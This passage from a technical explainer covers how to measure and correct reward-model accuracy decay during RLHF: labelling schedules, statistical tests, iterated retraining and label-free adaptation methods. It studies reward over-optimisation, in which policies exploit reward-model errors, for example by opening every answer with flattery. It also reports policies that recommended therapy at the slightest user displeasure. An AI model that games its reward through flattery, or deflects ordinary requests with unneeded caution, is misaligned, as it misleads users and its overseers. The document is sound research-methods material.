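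A full measurement schedule might consist of six rounds of 1,400 pairs. A second person labels 300 pairs in each round to track agreement, and each of the five later rounds includes 200 old pairs to detect changes in the labellers. That makes 11,200 labels:

$$6\times1{,}400 + 6\times300 + 5\times200 = 11{,}200.$$

At Skywork's prices, the labels would cost between 1,120 and 7,840 dollars. Expert audits could easily cost more. If experts check 150 pairs in each of six rounds at an assumed 20 dollars a pair, the audits add 18,000 dollars.

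Time may be the tighter limit. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, each later round would take four to seven days, and a policy can change a lot in a week of training. Developers can pause training until the results arrive, or continue training and accept that each result measures the reward model's accuracy on an older policy's outputs.

If nobody needs the results during training, it is better to save the checkpoints and have people label all the pairs together afterwards, in random order, so that developers don't mistake changes in the labellers for changes in the policy. Saved checkpoints also let developers use fewer labels to find when accuracy began to fall. If accuracy was fine at the start and poor at the end, they can collect labels for the middle checkpoint, then for the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. With 15 checkpoints in between, four rounds are enough,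 as long as accuracy fell once and didn't recover.

### Spacing the rounds

The simplest schedule is to collect labels at fixed intervals, such as once a week. Weekly rounds suit annotation companies, which deliver in weekly batches, and developers who retrain their models weekly. But how much the policy changes can vary greatly from week to week.

Scheduling labeling rounds by training step ties them to the run, and anyone can reproduce the schedule. But equal numbers of steps don't always change the policy by equal amounts. A thousand updates with a high learning rate move the policy much further than a thousand with a low one, and movement can also be fast early in training and slow later.

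KL divergence measures the change directly. Bai and colleagues found that the preference model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explain this by treating the change to the policy as small. The starting policy isn't at a peak or a trough of the reward, so the reward changes in proportion to a small change in the policy. KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero and therefore grows with the square of the change. Reward is then proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

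$$\Delta r \propto \varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \propto \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change.

If rounds are equally spaced in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, reward therefore rises by about the same amount between rounds. KL divergence in Anthropic's runs was typically below 100. Rounds at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would come at KL divergences of 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. With rounds every 20 units of KL divergence instead, the first would come at a $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 4.5, after almost half the gain in reward. The gold score also peaked there in the earlier worked example of over-optimisation, so the first check could come too late to prevent any of the damage.

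The relation doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls evenly. A policy can develop a serious flaw with only a small increase in KL divergence. If 5% of the starting model's responses open with flattery, the least KL divergence needed to raise that to 100% is $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. Every response could therefore open with flattery before the first round, at a KL divergence of 4. Same-checkpoint pairs would then miss the flaw, as the earlier table showed, so each round also needs some comparisons with the starting model.

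#### Rounds triggered by warning signs

Under a triggered schedule, a developer collects labels only when a cheaper measurement suggests that the reward model has become less accurate. Bai and colleagues ran their split-data test because, they wrote, checking snapshots with human labels could be "slow and expensive". A developer could trigger a round of labeling when two preference models trained in the same way begin to disagree more often. Suppose the two models rank 20% of same-checkpoint pairs differently at the start of training, and the developer decides to buy labels when that share reaches 25%. Scoring 10,000 pairs at each checkpoint measures the share to within a percentage point without human labels.

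When two models disagree on a pair, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed $1-D/2$. When $D$ is 25%, this limit is 87.5%, which is too loose to replace a measurement. Disagreement also misses errors that both models make, so the fixed labeling rounds have to continue, with disagreement triggering extra ones.

Labelling rounds triggered by a warning also need labellers who are available at short notice. If a team has to book mathematicians three weeks ahead, it can't start labelling until three weeks after the warning.

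### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

If accuracy hasn't changed, ten independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each have a combined chance of $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of giving at least one false alarm. Comparing every round with the same baseline lowers this chance somewhat because the tests share data, but it stays far above 5%. Retesting after every label and stopping at the first significant difference is certain to produce a false alarm eventually.

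When the number of rounds is fixed, developers can divide the 5% significance threshold among them, so that each of five comparisons uses 1%. The cutoff then rises from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors, and detecting the same fall with 80% power takes about 50% more labels.

When the number isn't fixed, a confidence sequence does the job. It is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, with at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Developers can therefore look whenever they like and stop for any reason. A simple version allows look $k$ a false-alarm rate of

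$$\frac{5\%}{k(k+1)}.$$

The allowed chance of error is 2.5% at the first look, 0.83% at the second and 0.17% at the fifth, and the total never exceeds 5% however many looks there are. The intervals widen from ±2.24 standard errors at the first look to ±3.14 at the fifth.

More refined methods can check for a fall in accuracy continuously. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, a test that allowed this roughly doubled the threshold for significance. With a fixed sample size, doubling the threshold from 1.96 to 3.92 standard errors would require almost three times as many labels to detect a given fall with 80% power. But continuous checking can allow labelling to stop early if the fall is large.

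#### A running total of misses

Some teams may prefer a steady trickle of labels, perhaps 50 a day from whatever the current policy writes. A CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for such streams. It keeps a running total of how much worse the results are than expected. To watch for a fall from 70% to 65%, the total after label $t$ is

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + 0.675 - z_t\big).$$

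The constant 0.675 is midway between the two accuracies, 70% and 65%. Each miss adds 0.675 to the total and each match subtracts 0.325, but the total never goes below zero. It tends to fall when accuracy is 70% and rise when accuracy is 65%.

If the alarm goes off at a total of 20, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 21,000 labels on average. If accuracy falls to 65%, the alarm goes off after about 640 labels on average, and if it falls to 60%, after about 250. Detection is this fast because the total can't drop below zero, so months of good results can't offset a recent fall.

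A CUSUM chart will always give a false alarm eventually, but developers can control how long that takes. The time also depends heavily on the baseline. If accuracy started at 69% but a small first round of labels put it at 70%, false alarms would come every 6,600 labels, about three times as often as with the correct baseline. Harder pairs or more careless labellers will also set off the alarm, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the reward model's accuracy has decayed.

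### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team has $7,000, enough for 10,000 labels at 70 cents each. It sets aside 1,200 labels to have a second person label 200 pairs in each of six rounds, and keeps 400 in reserve for an extra round. The remaining 8,400 labels could go into a few large rounds or many small ones.

| Rounds | Labels per round | Fall between two rounds detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
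| 3 | 2,800 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1,400 | 5 points |
| 12 | 700 | 7 points |

Six rounds of labeling is a reasonable compromise. Three could leave a bad policy in training for a third of the run or more, and twelve would miss most moderate falls in reward-model accuracy.

The baseline round should be larger than the later ones, because an error in the baseline affects every later comparison. With five later rounds, precision is best when the baseline has $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times as many labels as each later round. The team therefore labels 2,600 pairs before training and 1,160 at each later round, at square-root KL divergences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each pair comes from a different prompt, and the labels come from as many people as the team can recruit. At Skywork's pace, a later round takes three to five days, including the second labels.

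The reserve pays for one round of 400 pairs if two reward models trained on different splits of the data start to disagree more. Including that round, the team makes six comparisons with the baseline, so it uses a false-alarm rate of 0.83% for each. In a regular round, the alarm goes off when measured accuracy is more than 4.3 points below the baseline. A true fall of 5.8 points would trigger it 80% of the time. In the reserve round, accuracy would have to fall by about 9 points for the same chance of an alarm.

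With a label error rate of 0.16, a measured fall of 5.8 points corresponds to a true fall of about 8.5. With this budget, the team can therefore detect a serious decline but would often miss a true fall of five points. If the alarm goes off, the team can use the round's 1,160 labelled pairs to compare the old reward model with a newer one. If the two models rank 15% of the pairs differently, the team could detect a lead of about 3.2 points, provided none of the pairs were in the newer model's training data.

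## Retraining the reward model on fresh labels while still measuring it

Once developers have confirmed decay by comparing old and new reward models, they can stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint, strengthen the KL penalty or retrain the reward model. Only retraining can make the reward model accurate again on the policy's current outputs, but it uses up labels that developers also need to measure accuracy.

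### Stopping, going back or holding the policy closer

Stopping training takes no extra work and keeps whatever the policy has gained. If decay began early, though, the best policy may be an older checkpoint. People have to compare the candidates to find it, because the reward model's scores tend to keep rising as training continues. Going back to an older checkpoint is also a temporary fix, because if training resumes against the same reward model, the policy will probably learn to exploit the same errors again.

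A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Anthropic could have made its penalty much stronger. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100 subtracted only 0.1 points from the reward, and they say the penalty may have been unnecessary. But the penalty also holds back real improvements. Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a simulated labeller. Tuning the penalty helped, but the policies still did worse than those trained with the team's own method, which refits the reward model.

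Retraining takes the most work, since it requires new labels, a new reward model and usually a new training run for the policy. Anthropic and Meta both retrained their reward models routinely, without waiting for measured accuracy to fall.

### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Anthropic's team called its procedure iterated online RLHF. Each cycle had four steps.

1. Train the best policy possible against the current preference model.
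2. Let crowdworkers chat with that policy, alongside other snapshots, and collect their comparisons.
3. Add the new comparisons to all the earlier ones.
4. Train new preference models on the combined data, and new policies against them.

Each new policy started from the same initial model, not from the previous week's policy. The cycle ran roughly weekly for about five weeks and produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week.

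Bai and colleagues attributed their preference models' poor calibration at high scores to a shortage of high-scoring responses. The cycle was meant to supply more of them, because a policy trained to score highly writes such responses. The final preference model gave higher scores to the online responses than to those from earlier systems. That is weak evidence of better quality, because the policies had been trained to score highly on similar preference models, but crowdworkers also preferred the online policies.

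All 22,000 comparisons were about helpfulness, but the clearest over-optimisation the team describes, from earlier in the project, concerned harmlessness. Some policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. Fresh labels correct only the errors that the labelling task lets people express, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped much. Crowdworkers in the red-teaming task picked the more harmful response, so they never showed the model what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. The team partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

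### Meta's weekly batches

Meta's cycle was much larger. *Llama 2* reports 1,418,091 comparisons on helpfulness and safety, or about 101,000 on average for each of the 14 weekly batches. Meta held out 1,000 examples from every batch for testing and trained the reward models on the rest, together with public preference data. A test set of 1,000 measures accuracy to within about three points, and it used only 1% of Meta's labels.

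The 14 batches led to only five versions of the chat model. For the early versions, the developers used rejection sampling, in which they drew several answers to each prompt from the latest model and fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. After the fourth version, they added PPO. A PPO run on the largest model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. Weekly labels could therefore guide the next version but arrived too slowly to correct a run in progress.

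One mistake in this process shows why developers should keep old material. The developers trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it got worse at some things, such as rhyming in poems. They noticed this by reading outputs, then added the best answers from all previous versions to the training data, which they say solved the problem. A test using only new prompts could easily have missed the loss, but comparing versions on a fixed set of prompts that included poems could have caught it.

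### Better data or just more of it?

Crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's online policies to policies trained on the earlier, "static" data. But the online policies also benefited from a preference model with about 20% more data and a context twice as long, and from improved reinforcement learning settings.

The controlled experiment described earlier removed these advantages. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, each against a preference model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers still clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on an even mixture of all three kinds of comparisons over the one whose preference model was trained only on comparisons from the initial model.

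About 30,000 comparisons from improved systems were more useful than 30,000 further comparisons from the initial model. The experiment doesn't show how much of this benefit came from the online policies, since half of the 30,000 came from best-of-several sampling. Each policy also trained on the prompts from its own comparison data, so the prompts differed as well as the labels. The workers who judged the final policies were probably more similar to those who labelled the online data than to those who labelled the first batches, which may have given a preference model trained on recent labels an advantage unrelated to the policy's outputs.

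### Why one label can't do both jobs

A reward model partly memorises the pairs it trains on, so its accuracy on them is too high. Suppose it is right on 66% of new pairs and on 90% of pairs it has seen. If a quarter of the test pairs slip into the training data, measured accuracy is

$$0.75\times66\% + 0.25\times90\% = 72\%.$$

In the running example, that would look like a full recovery from decay.

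Splitting a conversation between the training and test sets can leak labels even when no pair appears in both. In Anthropic's interface, the chat continued from the response that the worker chose. If the second turn of a conversation is a test pair and the third is a training pair, the third turn's prompt includes the response chosen in the second, which reveals the test label. Developers should assign whole conversations, not single comparisons, to training or testing. If they reuse test prompts in later rounds, they should also keep those prompts out of the reward model's training data. The policy can still train on these prompts because its training doesn't use the labels, and its responses will then include any ways of exploiting the reward model that it has learned on them.

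Training and measurement also call for different pairs. Retraining gains most per label from pairs on which the reward model is unsure, while an accuracy estimate needs pairs drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities. Suppose the reward model is right on 66% of random pairs but only 57% of the pairs it finds hardest. After retraining, it is right on 72% of random pairs, but still only 57% of the pairs it now finds hardest. If developers measured accuracy only on the hardest pairs, which they select for training, they would see no improvement. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the software always takes the hardest pairs, because the other pairs have no chance of being selected.

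### Splitting a labelling round

Suppose a team buys 5,000 labels in a round and already has 100,000 training comparisons. It can divide the new labels like this.

1. Draw 1,500 same-checkpoint pairs at random, from conversations reserved for testing.
2. Choose the other 3,500 pairs in whatever way will teach the reward model most.
3. Before any retraining, score the 1,500 pairs with the current reward model. This gives its on-policy accuracy.
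4. Retrain on the old comparisons plus the 3,500 new ones.
5. Score the 1,500 pairs with the new reward model, and compare it with the old one.
6. Store the 1,500 pairs with the name of the checkpoint that wrote them, and use them only for testing.

Holding out these pairs reduces the reward model's accuracy only slightly. If accuracy rises by about one point with each doubling of the data, as the fit to Anthropic's results suggested, training on 1,500 more comparisons would add about a fiftieth of a point. Fresh comparisons may improve accuracy several times as much as old ones, but even then the loss is small compared with the benefit of measuring accuracy to within about 2.4 points.

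A team with fewer labels can use some of them twice, by testing the old reward model on every random pair before training the new one on a subset. For example, it could score all 1,500 pairs with the old model, train the new model on 500 of them and test it on the remaining 1,000, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points. The team must then record which pairs the new model was trained on.

The team should keep the test set from before training and from every round. These sets fill in the table of reward-model versions and rounds, and they also show whether a retrained reward model is still accurate on earlier policies' outputs. Anthropic restarted policy training in each cycle, so each new policy again produced the kinds of output that earlier policies had written. A reward model that had become accurate on the latest outputs but lost accuracy on the early ones would have given the next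 policy inaccurate rewards from its first steps.

Repeatedly using a test set to choose between reward models makes the chosen model's measured accuracy too high, even if no test pair enters the training data. Suppose a team trains ten equally good reward models, any two of which disagree on 15% of 1,000 test pairs, and keeps the one with the highest measured accuracy. That accuracy will on average be about 1.3 percentage points too high, because the team has selected for luck. Choosing the model on one half of the pairs and reporting its accuracy on the other half avoids this bias.

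### Keeping old comparisons and restarting the policy

Anthropic combined all its data and started every policy afresh, but did not test the alternatives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several designs using simulated labels from a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, which labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four cycles. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Most designs ran with eight random seeds.

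The team tried training the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, and on an equal sample from each cycle that kept the total constant. Training on all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the policy's gold score collapsed to below zero in the first cycle, but by the fourth cycle it stayed positive with all three kinds of training data.

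Training on all the comparisons may work better mostly because there are more of them. By the fourth cycle, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as much data as the others. With datasets of equal size, mixing old and new comparisons worked only slightly better than using the newest alone. The datasets were also very small. In the experiments by Gao's team, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not apply here, but some of the improvement after the first cycle may come from finally having enough data.

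The choice of starting policy had a larger effect. Restarting from the supervised model in each cycle was most reliable. When each policy continued from the previous one, over-optimisation carried over, and the policy's mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth cycles, even though the reward model had new data by then. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training, which leaves the policy with fewer kinds of response to choose from. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters worked better, but the runs that had over-optimised most strongly still didn't recover.

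Retraining the reward model therefore doesn't repair the policy. In the flattery example, a corrected reward model would penalise flattery, but a policy that flatters in almost every answer produces very few plain answers for training to reward. Restarting the policy removes the habit, but the useful training then has to be repeated too.

Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, gave no clear advantage over using the newest one. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), combining the scores worked nearly as well as training on all the data. Gains diminished after three cycles for most designs, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four.

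### Measuring the new reward model again

Suppose the old reward model was right on 63% of pairs from the current policy, and the retrained one is right on 69% of the same pairs. The 69% was measured before any policy had trained against the new model. Training will then favour the responses that this model over-scores, which may differ from those the old one over-scored. If people label pairs from the resulting policy, the new model may be right on only 65% of them.

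This happened in every cycle of Wolf and colleagues' simulation. They rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and spread, then measured how much the two distributions differed. The difference shrank as the policy approached the outputs in the latest training data. It grew again in all four cycles as the policy moved further, fastest in the first. Average scores alone did not reveal all of this mismatch.

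When developers retrain the reward model in repeated rounds, the next round's random pairs provide the new measurement, so no extra labels are needed. The last round has no next round, so developers need to plan for one more set of test labels after the final policy has finished training. Anthropic's 67% accuracy on online pairs can't replace that last measurement, because those pairs came from policies trained against earlier preference models, not from the final policies.

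### Updating after every batch

If retraining weekly helps, retraining more often might help more. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), with a 9-billion-parameter policy and up to 200,000 labels. The labels came not from people but from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The simulator sampled each choice between responses from its predicted probabilities.

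The team compared four procedures.

| Procedure | When the models change | Which pairs get labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels | Random pairs from the starting policy |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels, from scratch | Random pairs from the latest policy |
| Continuous | After every 64 labels, by a small step | Random pairs from the latest policy |
| Continuous with exploration | After every 64 labels, by a small step | The pair with the most uncertain outcome among 16 responses |

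The last procedure finds the most uncertain pair using 100 small networks that share most of the reward model's parameters. It picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploring procedure matched offline training on 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from the choice of pairs and part from frequent updates. The paper plots all four procedures but doesn't quantify the benefit of continuous over periodic updating. It reports that the three procedures that kept collecting labels on the latest policy's outputs did much better than offline training, and that periodic updating improves as the period gets shorter. The period in the experiment was long, at 25,600 labels, which is more than Anthropic collected in all five of its online weeks.

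The paper also projects that a million labels would match the results of a billion. For offline training, this extends the fitted curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data tested, so it is little more than a guess. The same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the final policies, so if a policy learned to exploit the simulator's quirks, its measured performance would improve.

With continuous updating, earlier versions of the method collapsed after some number of batches. The policy's training signal for a response was the response's predicted probability of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance got +0.2 and the other response got −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal. A constant of 0.02, for example, would make these signals +0.22 and −0.18.

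The procedure would be awkward to run with human labellers, because each batch of labels has to be complete before the next update, and 20,000 labels fill about 313 batches. If 64 people worked at the same time and each took five minutes per pair, labelling would take about 26 hours, during which the training hardware would mostly sit idle.

Measurement fits this procedure fairly well, as long as the reward model scores each pair before training on it. If the pairs are random, each batch is then a small test of on-policy accuracy, and the results can be added to the running total of misses described earlier. The exploring procedure needs some random pairs for this purpose. Reserving four in every batch of 64 would yield about 1,250 test labels out of 20,000. Since the reward model changes after every batch, the measured accuracy is an average over many versions of it. To trace a fall in accuracy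 later, developers must save the reward model with each policy checkpoint.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

Some methods try to keep the reward model accurate on the current policy's outputs without collecting new human labels. Reward learning on policy, developed by Lang, Huang and Li, retrains the reward model on samples from the current policy. One version uses the samples without labels to improve the reward model's internal representation of them. The other adds synthetic preference labels and trains on them as it would on human labels.

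Off-policy correction refits the reward model to the original human labels, weighted towards the current policy's outputs as described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues do this after each stage of policy training. They then continue training the policy, measuring the KL penalty from its latest version instead of from the supervised model. They compared this method with ordinary PPO and with the synthetic-label version of reward learning on policy, which they implemented themselves because they found no public implementation. The figures are win rates against reference responses, as judged by a gold reward model.

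| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Reward learning on policy | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Off-policy correction, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Off-policy correction did best in all four tests, and reward learning on policy did worse than PPO in three of them. However, reward learning on policy trained for fewer steps on the summaries, and a competing group implemented it and may not have gotten the best results from it.

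It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. In a separate summarization experiment with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, with the original reward model unchanged, raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also corrects the reward model, reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point, and the remaining one to four points are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

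The weights were also almost equal in the language experiments, because the team raised them to the power 0.001 to keep large weights from making the estimate unstable. A pair that had become a million times as probable would count only 1.4% more than before. Weights this similar can hardly have changed the reward model much, although weighting without the exponent clearly worked in the team's toy problem.

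Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a third approach, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. The reward model receives both the text and the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy predicts its next word. The team found that these activations were more alike for responses with the same human preference label than for those with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. A small added component combines the activations with the reward model's own representation of the response, and the activations' influence grows as training proceeds.

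After each policy update, R2M trains only this component and the reward model's final scoring layer. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Another term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group of responses. Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, and by 6.3% on summarisation.

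These gains don't show that the reward model ranks the policy's outputs more accurately. R2M's preference labels come from the reward model's own scores, and the ranking loss always falls when the gap between the two scores grows. If the top-scoring response is a flattering one that people dislike, training on that pair increases its lead. Wider gaps also give the policy a stronger training signal, which may explain some of the improvement. They would distort the calibration check too. If a typical gap grows from 1 to 2, the implied accuracy rises from 73% to 88%, even if people's choices haven't changed.

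The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the reward model's error $\epsilon$ with and without R2M:

$$\epsilon_{\text{R2M}} \le \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C + L\,\Delta\mathcal{D}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{ordinary}} \le C + L\,\Delta\mathcal{D}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $\Delta\mathcal{D}$ measures the distribution shift. R2M lowers the first term of the bound but leaves the distribution-shift term unchanged. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

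None of these methods obtains new information about what people prefer. Two groups could give identical labels to the starting model's responses, even if one likes a habit that the policy has since acquired and the other hates it. All three methods would produce the same adapted reward model for both groups, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

Human labels can determine whether an adaptation helped. The test requires few labels because people need to label only the pairs of current-policy outputs on which the original and adapted reward models disagree. The adapted model needs the same test again after the policy has trained against it.
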